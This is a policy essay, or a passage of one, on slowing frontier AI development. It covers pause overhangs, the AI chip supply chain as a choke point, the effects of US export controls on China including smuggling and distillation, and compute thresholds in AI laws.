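A delay is wasted if nobody works on safety during it, or if the work fails. Gan's scenario uses judgements from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, developers have to make the final model 57 times less dangerous to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe under a ceiling of roughly 1 per cent. That means halving the danger almost six times. Each halving takes about three months if all computing power goes to safety research, so the work takes about 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research were less than 57 per cent as productive as he assumes, no policy could keep the risk under the ceiling and meet the deadline.

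His preferred policy is to do the safety research before developing the stronger models. At the lowest productivity for which this works, it leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 per cent at full speed, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services. Those figures reflect the forecasters' pessimism, since the 75 per cent is assumed, not measured. The sensible response to the worry about wasted time is to attach conditions to a delay, such as requiring developers to give the computing power they free up to safety research. The biologists who paused their work in 1974 had a definite task of this kind.

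Patients have a stronger objection to delay. Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day, or about seven million in six weeks. AI available today would save few of them, because new treatments need trials and then years to reach everyone. But if AI eventually prevents most deaths, a six-week delay means six more weeks of deaths it would have prevented. Poor people also have more to gain from growth, and Jones expects them to be more willing to take risks for it. A government can reduce the harm from delay by slowing only the most capable general systems and leaving medical tools alone, though the general systems may be the ones that would find the cures. Patients and the poor would also die in a catastrophe, so they have reason to want a shorter delay, but not necessarily none.

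Slowing careful developers may also let careless ones catch up. Gan reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Bostrom rather likes pauses in which a leading developer uses its own lead to take precautions, since they end on their own when a competitor catches up. He puts current leads at a few months, so these pauses would be short. A longer delay would need the rival's agreement or some control over its supplies.

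### Overhang

An overhang consists of resources that pile up during a pause and allow a sudden jump when it ends. Suppose the computing power a developer can put into one training run grows fivefold a year. (Gan assumes that a lab's total compute doubles every six months, which is fourfold a year.) A government bans large training runs for a year but lets companies keep buying chips. On the day the ban ends, developers can start a run five times as large as the largest one before it, a size they would otherwise have worked up to over the year.

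The 5C model then arrives at about the same time as it would have without the ban, and nobody has had any experience with the models in between. The year of safety research still has some value, and developers might hesitate to make such a large jump. But for models of that size, a pause that covers only training provides almost no extra time. Bostrom lists this as one of the ways a pause could do harm, and adds that progress in algorithms would make the jump larger.

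Limits on chip supply shrink the jump after a pause, because the jump equals the growth in usable computing power during the pause. If developers get no new chips that year and cannot reassign chips that are serving customers, the largest run they can start at the end is still C. Growth resumes from there, and the 5C model arrives a full year late. If the limits still let computing power double, developers can start at 2C and reach 5C about seven months late.

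Chip limits don't stop algorithms from becoming more efficient, which reduces the computing power needed to reach a given capability. If better methods cut that requirement to a third during the year, a run of size C achieves what used to take 3C, even with no new chips. If only training is paused, this gain multiplies with the growth in the chip supply, and the jump is fifteenfold. Chip makers could also stockpile chips or build new factories while they wait, which would move the overhang further up the supply chain. To avoid a jump, a government would have to lift its limits gradually, letting training runs grow in steps small enough for people to test each new model before developers train the next.

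## Why AI chips can serve as a choke point

Limiting chip supply can make a delay last longer than a ban on training alone would, but only if a government can control who gets the chips. Such control is more realistic for chips than for anything else a developer needs, because few companies can make them and nobody can copy them like a file.

### Compute compared with data, algorithms and people

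An AI developer needs compute, data, algorithms (the methods for training and running a model) and skilled people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares these inputs and finds that compute is the easiest to govern because of four properties.

- It is detectable, because the data centres needed for frontier training use so much electricity. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that the world had only about 140 data centres in the 100-megawatt class in 2023.
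- It is excludable. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect everyone else from it, and two people cannot use the same capacity at the same moment.
- It is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips and look up how fast each type runs.
- It comes from a concentrated supply chain, in which one or a few companies carry out several of the steps.

Anyone who downloads a published algorithm or data set can pass it on at almost no cost. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Talent is hard to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit what a government can do to control researchers. Sastry and colleagues concede that controls on compute do little against small, specialised models, some of which may be dangerous.

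### The supply chain, step by step

To make AI chips, machines use light to print billions of transistors on a disc of silicon called a wafer, a process known as lithography. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that print with it. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Akimitsu (2026) scores each step of the chain on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. A market with four equal suppliers scores 2,500, and US authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. EUV lithography scores the maximum of 10,000 because it has a single supplier.

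Factories then turn the wafers into processors. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does about 90 per cent of the world's advanced fabrication, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. The four largest designers of AI chips used only about 12 per cent of advanced production in 2025, since phones and computers need the same kind of wafer. Cutting all advanced output would therefore mostly affect other products, so a government would have to restrict particular customers or chip designs to limit AI chips.

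A processor's speed is wasted while it waits for data, so AI chips have stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor. Three companies make nearly all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Akimitsu's concentration index for this market is 4,174, the same as for a market with 2.4 suppliers of equal size.

Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory with dense wiring. Akimitsu finds that TSMC also does close to 90 per cent of this work for AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) says there is no alternative at a comparable scale, though Counterpoint Research's *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026) describes Intel's effort to sell one. The four largest AI chip designers took over 90 per cent of the world's advanced packaging and HBM in 2025, so restrictions on either would fall almost entirely on AI.

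A choke point can remain after a shortage eases. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) dates the packaging shortage to late 2024 and early 2025, after which memory became the scarcer part. TSMC's packaging capacity grew roughly fivefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. That eased the shortage, but customers still depended on TSMC.

The companies that design AI chips are mostly American. According to Epoch AI, chips designed by Nvidia provide over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and chips designed by Google and Amazon provide much of the rest.

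These shares by designer don't show who owns the chips or where they are. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the share of Chinese companies at just over 5 per cent, excluding smuggled chips and capacity they rent abroad. Epoch AI also estimates that the United States hosted about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI clusters in May 2025 and China hosted 15 per cent. China's two figures differ partly because they come from different data sets and dates. Ownership and location can also differ, since an American company can put Nvidia chips in a building in Norway, which Norwegian authorities could shut down.

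Data centres need land, permits and a connection to the electricity grid. The main finding of the Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* is that investors should care more about how soon they can get power than about what it costs. A government can therefore slow construction by delaying permits and grid connections, but it has no such control over data centres in other countries.

The table shows which governments could restrict each step and how long a restriction would take to have an effect. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers fabricate a chip 16 weeks before shipment and package it 8 weeks before shipment. The other times in the table are rough judgements.

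| Step | Governments with power over it | Time until the restriction is felt |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | The Netherlands, and the United States through American technology in the machines | Years, because machines already installed keep working. Sooner if ASML also stops servicing them |
| Fabrication | Taiwan, and the United States through American tools | About 16 weeks |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea and the United States | At least 8 weeks, longer if buyers have stocks |
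| Packaging | Taiwan, and the United States through American tools | About 8 weeks |
| Design and sale | The United States, for the leading designers | At once for shipments, weeks or months later for working clusters |
| Data centres and power | The country where the building stands | At once for an order to shut down, years for a refusal to permit new sites |

The United States can restrict exports by foreign companies because it claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that American export controls extend to chipmaking equipment, notably ASML's EUV machines. But these companies also answer to their own governments, so the controls work best when those governments agree.

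### Cutting others off and watching them

*Weaponised interdependence*, by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), explains how a state can turn this kind of position into power. Global networks tend to have a few hubs with far more connections than everyone else, they point out. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut off its adversaries, which they call the chokepoint effect. It can also use the hub to gather information about everyone who depends on it, which they call the panopticon effect, after a prison design in which one guard could watch every inmate. Many scholars had instead expected trade and shared networks to restrain governments, because each side could hurt the other.

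To exploit a hub on its territory, a state needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to the companies running the hub. The United States and its allies could use the messaging system through which banks arrange international transfers to collect information and exclude other countries' banks, as long as they agreed. On the internet, the United States could get information from American companies without anyone's consent, but it lacked the domestic institutions to make those companies shut other countries out.

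Farrell and Newman studied finance and the internet and mention supply chains only in passing. Chips resemble the financial case because allies each have authority over some of the hubs. The panopticon effect may matter as much as the power to refuse sales, because a regulator who can see the order books of TSMC and Nvidia can tell who will soon have enough compute for a very large training run. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international register of AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a stricter system that would track every new chip from fabrication to installation in a controlled building.

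Systems for tracking AI chips would have to start at the factory. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments can track new production considerably more easily than chips already sold, because so few factories make them. Smuggled chips may leave no sales record.

### New chips and the installed stock

A choke point in the supply chain controls additions to the world's computing power. It takes nothing away from those who already have chips:

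fleet next year = fleet today + deliveries − chips that wear out

Suppose a country has a fleet of 100 units, and deliveries of 150 units over the next year would bring it to 250. If a government halves deliveries to 75 units a year, then, ignoring wear, the fleet reaches 175 units after one year and 250 after two, which is a year later than without the restriction.

The delay grows the longer the restriction stays in place. If the fleet had kept growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, it would have reached 625 units after two years. At 75 units a year, it takes seven years to reach that size, and few governments could hold deliveries flat for that long.

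If deliveries stop completely, the fleet of 100 units shrinks only as chips fail or their owners retire them. If a tenth of the remaining chips wore out each year, the fleet would take between six and seven years to halve. If factories stopped starting new chips, those already in production would keep arriving for about 16 weeks. At 150 units a year, that would add 46 units to the fleet.

Buyers who expect a restriction can stockpile. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers in December 2024, before new American controls effectively closed that market.

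Fast growth makes a choke point more useful. The world's AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and at that rate chips from the past 12 months provide about 70 per cent of the total. However, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the existing stock at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, data-centre processors that Nvidia introduced in 2022. A choke point also cannot stop people from running a dangerous model they already have, which Barnett notes may need only a few such processors.

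### China's answer

China controls choke points of its own earlier in the supply chain. It mined 60 per cent of the world's rare earths for magnets in 2024 and refined 91 per cent, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). Rare earths are 17 metals that manufacturers use in electric motors, weapons and electronics. China also supplied 99 per cent of the world's gallium, a separate metal used in some specialised chips, as Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* reports.

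In December 2024 Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, which observers widely saw as retaliation for new American limits on chip technology. In April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* describes a much broader rule from that October, which would have required companies outside China to get Beijing's permission to export any technology in which Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of the value. The United States claims similar authority over foreign products made with its technology. Trump responded to the rule by threatening a 100 per cent tariff and a ban on exports of critical software.

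Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a truce later that month in Busan, South Korea, and in November China suspended the October rules for a year. In return, the United States delayed a rule that would have extended its export controls to companies half-owned by firms on its blacklist, according to Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025). China also suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, but Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* reported that the April licensing requirements stayed in force. The existing American controls also remained, and Trump said that Nvidia's newest chips would still not go to China.

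In November 2026 China briefly extended the truce, continuing its suspension of the October rules until 10 January 2027 and of the ban until 27 January. In Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund notes that exporters still need licences and that China still forbids sales to American military users. Beijing can therefore restore the wider restrictions quickly if trade talks go badly.

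The scholars whom Farrell and Newman criticised were partly right, because each side depends on the other, though at different hubs. A government that restricts chips must expect its rival to retaliate through whichever hub the rival controls. Akimitsu adds that the danger is losing these minerals altogether, because they make up so little of a chip's cost that even a large price rise would barely matter.

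### Does pressure speed up substitutes?

A common objection to using a choke point is that doing so encourages alternatives. A Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from someone else, which gives domestic suppliers the sales they need to improve. Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power in the year to April 2026, after tighter American controls interrupted Nvidia's official exports.

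This is reasonable evidence that American pressure shifts purchases, but weaker evidence that it closes the gap. Epoch AI compared the chips by their rated speed, which may overstate how well they perform in practice. Chinese companies' share of the world's computing power has also fallen over time. Beijing also contributed to the shift by telling its biggest technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's processors. China had been subsidising its chip industry for years before the United States imposed broad controls in 2022, so some of the shift would have happened anyway.

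Extra money is of limited help when the missing technology is very hard to make. EUV machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. In late 2025, two years after China first restricted gallium exports, Tom's Hardware judged that Western alternatives were still years from producing much, even though gallium should be far easier to replace than EUV machines. Gallium is a by-product of aluminium ores, and Akimitsu shows that China's dominance in critical minerals comes mainly from refining capacity, not geology.

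Restrictions probably speed up the development of substitutes, but not enough to undermine a delay of a year or two, though they could if the restrictions lasted a decade. Barnett warns that if chip production spread to more suppliers, governments would find it much harder to track, and the spread would be difficult to reverse. Using a choke point for small trade advantages may therefore make it less effective when a country later wants to slow a dangerous technology.

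Substitutes for frontier AI chips also become good enough before they equal the originals. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, nobody today could secretly build a factory that can make frontier chips, because it would be too large and complex. But as developers need less compute to reach a dangerous capability, older factories and slower chips will be enough.

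## What the US chip export controls have achieved

The American controls on exports of AI chips are the largest trial so far of a choke point in computing power, but they are meant to slow AI development in China, not everywhere. When Nvidia cannot sell a chip to a Chinese company, it can usually sell it to someone else, because shortages of packaging and memory have limited its output more than weak demand has. The controls change who gets the chips more than how many are made, and American developers may get theirs sooner. They are good evidence on whether a government can keep compute from a determined buyer, but much weaker evidence on what would happen if every developer had less compute.

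### Four years of changing rules

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first rules in October 2022. Exporters needed a licence, which the bureau would normally refuse, to sell China any chip that exceeded two limits, one on its processing speed and one on the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had nearly the full speed of its best processor but slower links. In October 2023 the bureau dropped the limit on links and relied mainly on a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

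TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800 (1,980 times 8). The 2023 rules restrict chips that score 4,800 or more, along with some slower ones. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. It had a low score but fast memory, so it was poor for training but good for running finished models.

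| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | Allowed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | Allowed until April 2025, then again under licence from that summer |
| H200 | 15,800 | Case-by-case licences from January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 | Restricted |

In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Framework, which extended license requirements to most of the world so that chips could not reach China through third countries. Close allies could buy freely, while most other countries faced a cap on how many chips they could buy. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework.

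The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical essay from 2025, explains that supporters of the ban saw the H20 as the last choke point in hardware, because newer AI systems need so much computing power to run. By August the administration had agreed to let Nvidia sell the chip in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December Trump offered the same kind of deal, at 25 per cent, for the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing licence applications for chips of that class case by case, instead of usually refusing them.

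Few H200s seem to have reached China under these licences, partly because Beijing discouraged its companies from buying them. Nvidia said in November 2026 that it had stopped selling them.

### Congress and the Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought chips from Nvidia, came under investigation for possible violations of American export controls. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026 after reports of an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence agencies suspect of spying for China, according to AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026). Megaspeed said that it takes its duties under export law "extremely seriously". Nvidia reinstated Huang eleven days later after consulting the US government. Its statement, reprinted in Mint's *Nvidia brings back Jensen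 Huang as CEO amid China ‘spy’ affair row*, promised that the board would continue its own investigation.

The controls should be judged by whether chips got through. *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia as questions swirl about Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Washington has blacklisted Megaspeed. On 1 December, Jensen Huang conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law and had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them.

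The affair helped three bills that had been in Congress for months. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) described a move in July to attach them to the annual defence act. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland) reports that on 3 December the last senior lawmaker whose approval they needed gave it. Congress still has to pass the act, which it has done every year for half a century.

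- The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and let Congress stop licences, much as it can with arms sales.
- The MATCH Act concerns the machines that make chips.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips.

The MATCH Act may matter most in the long run. China cannot buy EUV machines, but its largest chipmaker, SMIC, makes fairly advanced chips with an older kind of machine that uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The version of the bill introduced in April would have banned sales of the better DUV machines anywhere in China and given allies 150 days to adopt equivalent rules, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. American toolmakers are not allowed to service equipment in advanced Chinese factories, but ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points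 out that their Dutch and Japanese competitors still can. An earlier draft would have banned those competitors from doing this work, while the December version would require them to get American permission.

The bills would also put the controls into law, so a president could no longer trade them away. The current controls are too easy to reverse. Between April 2025 and January 2026, the government banned one chip, allowed it again for a fee, and then allowed a much better one. No new evidence about the danger of Chinese AI explains these changes. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that such reversals leave allies in the supply chain unable to plan.

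### Rented computing power

A Chinese company that could not import H100 chips could still rent thousands of them in a data centre abroad. The US Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that its rules did not cover renting out computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the customer.

In mid-November 2026, the bureau (BIS, 2026) released a rule meant to close this gap. It requires a licence for chips in any data centre, anywhere, that gives companies based in China or some 20 other restricted countries access to more than 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that at about 750 H100s. A cluster of that size would need about 230 days for a training run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which 10,000 H100s can finish in 17 days. The limit therefore leaves room for research and modest services but makes fast frontier training very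 difficult.

A US rule on remote access to advanced computing requires suppliers to ask who ultimately owns a data centre's customers and to treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). It also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Framework. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the rule's limit have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

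The rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that authority. The AI OVERWATCH Act also contains provisions on remote access, which could settle whether BIS has the authority.

### Smuggled chips

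Nobody knows how many restricted chips have reached China. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. If Chinese companies openly own about 5 per cent of a world stock of 15 million H100 equivalents, they have about 750,000. One year's smuggling would add little to that stock at the low end of the range but would increase it substantially at the high end.

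Criminal cases show that some chip smuggling is large-scale. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, or about 5,000 chips at around $30,000 each. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro over sales of about $2.5 billion to a company in South-East Asia, alleging that many of the servers went on to China. If the allegations are true, that case alone could involve tens of thousands of chips. Criminal cases give a minimum for the amount smuggled but little idea of the total, because they include only people who were caught.

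Most known schemes hide the final customer behind an intermediary in a country that may legally buy the chips. Sellers can easily miss or ignore this. Export law treats a seller who deliberately avoids learning the facts as if they knew them, so investigators care a great deal about what Nvidia's managers believed about Megaspeed.

### Huawei's output

China can also replace the missing chips with its own. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who headed BIS, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading AI chip in 2026. These counts overstate Huawei's capacity relative to Nvidia's, because each Huawei chip does less work than Nvidia's best. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper in favour of tighter controls, cites a comparison based on the two companies' product plans. In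 that comparison, Huawei produces 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent as much in 2027.

Huawei's production could hold steady even as its share falls, which is what happens if Nvidia's output doubles between the two years. But level output would be a poor result for a company that Beijing supports with large subsidies and a nearly captive home market, and it suggests that manufacturing limits Huawei more than demand does. Anthropic points to China's lack of EUV machines and its difficulty making high-bandwidth memory at scale.

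Some of Huawei's earlier progress also relied on manufacturing outside China. In 2024 analysts found a processor made by TSMC inside one of Huawei's AI chips, although TSMC was not allowed to supply the company. Production figures from those years therefore overstate what Chinese factories could do on their own.

### From compute to capability

The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank and a supporter of the controls, has estimated how far a shortage of compute holds Chinese developers back. According to ChinaTalk's summary of the main results, the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with compute in the past, that advantage should put the Americans about 13 months ahead.

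The link between a ratio of 16 and a lead of 13 months is easier to see with a formula:

lead in years = log(compute ratio) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)

Effective compute takes account of better algorithms as well as more chips. The institute's 16-fold ratio and its estimate of the lead are consistent if effective compute grows about 13-fold a year, which would happen if compute grew fourfold and algorithms became a little over three times as efficient. The lead is sensitive to this rate. If effective compute grew eightfold a year, the same ratio would mean a lead of 16 months. A 16-fold ratio is four doublings, so on the institute's figures each halving of a developer's compute sets it back a little over three months.

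The actual American lead seems to be shorter. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capabilities index and measures how long Chinese models take to match the best American score. Since 2023 the gap has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14 months. The institute attributes most of the difference between 13 months and seven months to distillation.

In distillation, a developer sends prompts to one model and trains another on the answers. CNAS (2026) emphasizes that many companies do this legitimately, for example to make small versions of their own models. The dispute is over developers who distill a competitor's model without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Chinese companies had run such campaigns against its models, with about 16 million exchanges in total, and in September it described one by Alibaba with 151 million. The institute estimates that distillation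 recovers about 6.5 months for Chinese developers. It calibrates this figure against experiments in which DeepSeek trained smaller models on the output of its own reasoning model.

Subtracting 6.5 from 13 gives a gap of 6.5 months, very close to what Epoch AI observes. The match is only weak support for this calculation, because the distillation estimate rests on little evidence and several other factors affect the gap. ChinaTalk's writer thinks that American companies keep their best models in-house for months, which would add about two months to the true lead. He also thinks Chinese developers gain more than 6.5 months by following, since they can wait and buy training data once it is much cheaper. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a think tank, gives distillation less credit, and told DW that Kimi, a leading Chinese model, owes much of its success to talent, infrastructure and resources.

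The next year or so may help to settle this. Anthropic says early evidence shows that its new defences cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. If the defences hold and the institute is right, the gap should grow towards a year. If they hold but the gap stays at seven months, distillation was probably less important than the institute believes. The test will be imperfect because the defences hide a model's reasoning but not the code it writes. Chinese developers can still train on that code and check it by running it.

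### Is the gap closing?

Other estimates disagree about whether the gap is narrowing. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind and concluded that China was falling further behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The UK's AI Security Institute found that on cyber tasks the best Chinese open-weight models trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, NDTV reports. Bloomberg Intelligence found that the gap in test scores fell to 6 per cent in the summer of 2026, from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*.

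Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (July 2026) based its headline on Kimi K3, a near-frontier model that cost 40 per cent less to use. One strong release can make the gap look very small for a few weeks, until the next American model comes out.

Part of the disagreement comes from the tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse in CAISI's private tests than in its developer's own report, which suggests that public tests may overstate the ability of models whose developers have prepared for them. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, also distinguishes two gaps: how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability, and how long the follower will need to reach the leader's. All the estimates in months measure the first. The second could be much longer if a shortage of chips makes the next step harder for Chinese developers than the last one was.

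### Why none of these figures measures the controls

A seven-month gap is evidence that the controls worked only if the gap would have been smaller without them. Epoch AI's series starts in 2023, after the first rules, so it has no earlier years to compare against. Chinese developers would probably have been behind even without the controls.

Chinese AI companies lack compute partly because they have less money. In testimony to the House committee on China, the analyst Kyle Chan attributed the shortage to a combination of export controls and limited capital, especially among start-ups. Beijing also reduces the companies' compute by pressing them not to buy from Nvidia, so the 16-to-1 ratio would include the effect of that pressure as well as that of US export controls.

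The capability gap is also hard to interpret because ideas spread despite chip controls. Researchers change jobs, and one laboratory's success shows others that a method is worth trying. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. A small gap may therefore mean that the controls failed, or that they cut compute but ideas and model outputs compensated for much of the loss.

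A rough calculation shows how much depends on the missing comparison. It assumes that each halving of compute causes a 3.25-month delay, and that distillation always recovers half of any lead from having more compute.

| Chinese compute without controls, as a share of American | Lead from compute due to the controls | Left after distillation |
|---|---|---|
| One-eighth | 3.25 months | 1.6 months |
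| One-quarter | 6.5 months | 3.25 months |
| One-half | 9.75 months | 4.9 months |
| Equal | 13 months | 6.5 months |

The first two rows seem more realistic than the last two, because American companies can spend much more than Chinese ones. On these assumptions, the controls have put Chinese models perhaps two to three months further behind. That is a small effect for a policy that cut Chinese compute by a half or three-quarters, and it is small largely because of distillation.

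### Can better algorithms replace chips?

Chatham House argues that chips are not a lasting choke point for AI, because developers now gain a great deal from more efficient algorithms, and small models in wide use may matter more economically than the largest ones. Its main example is DeepSeek, which released a strong model for far less money than its American competitors despite the export controls.

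Anthropic replies that algorithmic progress depends on compute. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, and a laboratory with more chips can run more of them. It can also use any method it discovers or copies in a larger training run. Anthropic adds that executives at Chinese laboratories say a shortage of compute is one of their main constraints. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and would gain from tighter controls, but the executives have no obvious reason to exaggerate the effect of a policy they dislike, except perhaps to excuse slow progress.

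DeepSeek's success is also weaker evidence against the controls than it first appears. The company trained V3, the model that made it famous, on about 2,000 H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. This shows what good engineers could do with chips that the first rules failed to cover, but not that they could have done as well without them or would have gained little from ten times as many.

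Chatham House has a stronger case when it says that a single point of control will leak. It recommends several layers of control at once, including thresholds on training compute, limits on who can use powerful models and at what scale, and checks on cloud customers. The rule on rented computing power and measures against distillation are two such layers, and they cover routes that a ban on shipping chips leaves open.

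### What the lead is for

Anthropic wants the United States to turn its advantage in compute into a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It argues that companies skip safety tests and governments hesitate to regulate when the race is close, so beyond helping the United States compete, the controls might give it time to be careful. That lead is a forecast that depends on closing the loopholes and stopping distillation, and no one has yet managed either.

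The Cairo Review essay disputes the whole approach, arguing that the controls have made a shared international system of AI safety impossible and raised the risk of war over Taiwan. It reasons that Beijing might act against the island if it came to believe that American companies were close to a decisive advantage built on Taiwanese chips. The essay also puts the cost to chip companies at hundreds of billions of dollars. That seems high for Nvidia, which has had no trouble finding other buyers, and ASML still expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

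The essay's claim about cooperation is too strong. China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023, two weeks after the second round of American rules, so the controls did not prevent a first, fairly general agreement. The essay's worry is reasonable for a binding agreement, which would require much more trust. Chinese officials who hear Americans describe the controls as a way to stay ahead have little reason to believe that the US government wants limits for everyone's safety.

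The controls restrict only foreign buyers, so an American developer that is a year ahead can spend the whole year building something more dangerous. Both sides nevertheless assume that a lead will affect how the leader behaves.

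## Compute thresholds and why they weaken over time

Export controls restrict only foreign buyers, so imposing obligations on American developers requires a domestic law. That law must define which models it covers. Most lawmakers have used a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which the obligations apply.

### How a law picks out the models it covers

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that a legal definition of a frontier model can refer to technical inputs such as compute, to measured capabilities or to the way people use the model. Ideally the law would cover exactly the models that could do serious harm. But nobody can test a model before it exists, and experts disagree about how to test for danger afterwards. Compute is a convenient substitute because larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, and developers know roughly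 how much compute they will use before they start.

They can work it out with the rule of thumb of six FLOP per weight for each fragment of text. About two of the six go into predicting the next fragment, and four into calculating how to adjust the weights. Engineers also call weights parameters and fragments tokens. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens needs

6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁶ FLOP

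A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 100,000 chips about 29 days at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second per chip. Assembling that many chips takes planning. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that dependence on scale made frontier AI unusually easy to regulate, partly because officials could roughly predict the next model's capabilities from its training compute.

### The thresholds in force

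| Law | Threshold | Revenue test | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Above $500 million a year for the heavier duties | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Above $500 million a year for the heavier duties | January 2027 |

The EU uses two compute thresholds. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a model that generates language or images counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP, and its developer must document it. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Commission presumes that the model carries systemic risk, and the developer must also test it for dangerous weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Developers can contest the presumption, and the Commission can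 designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk.

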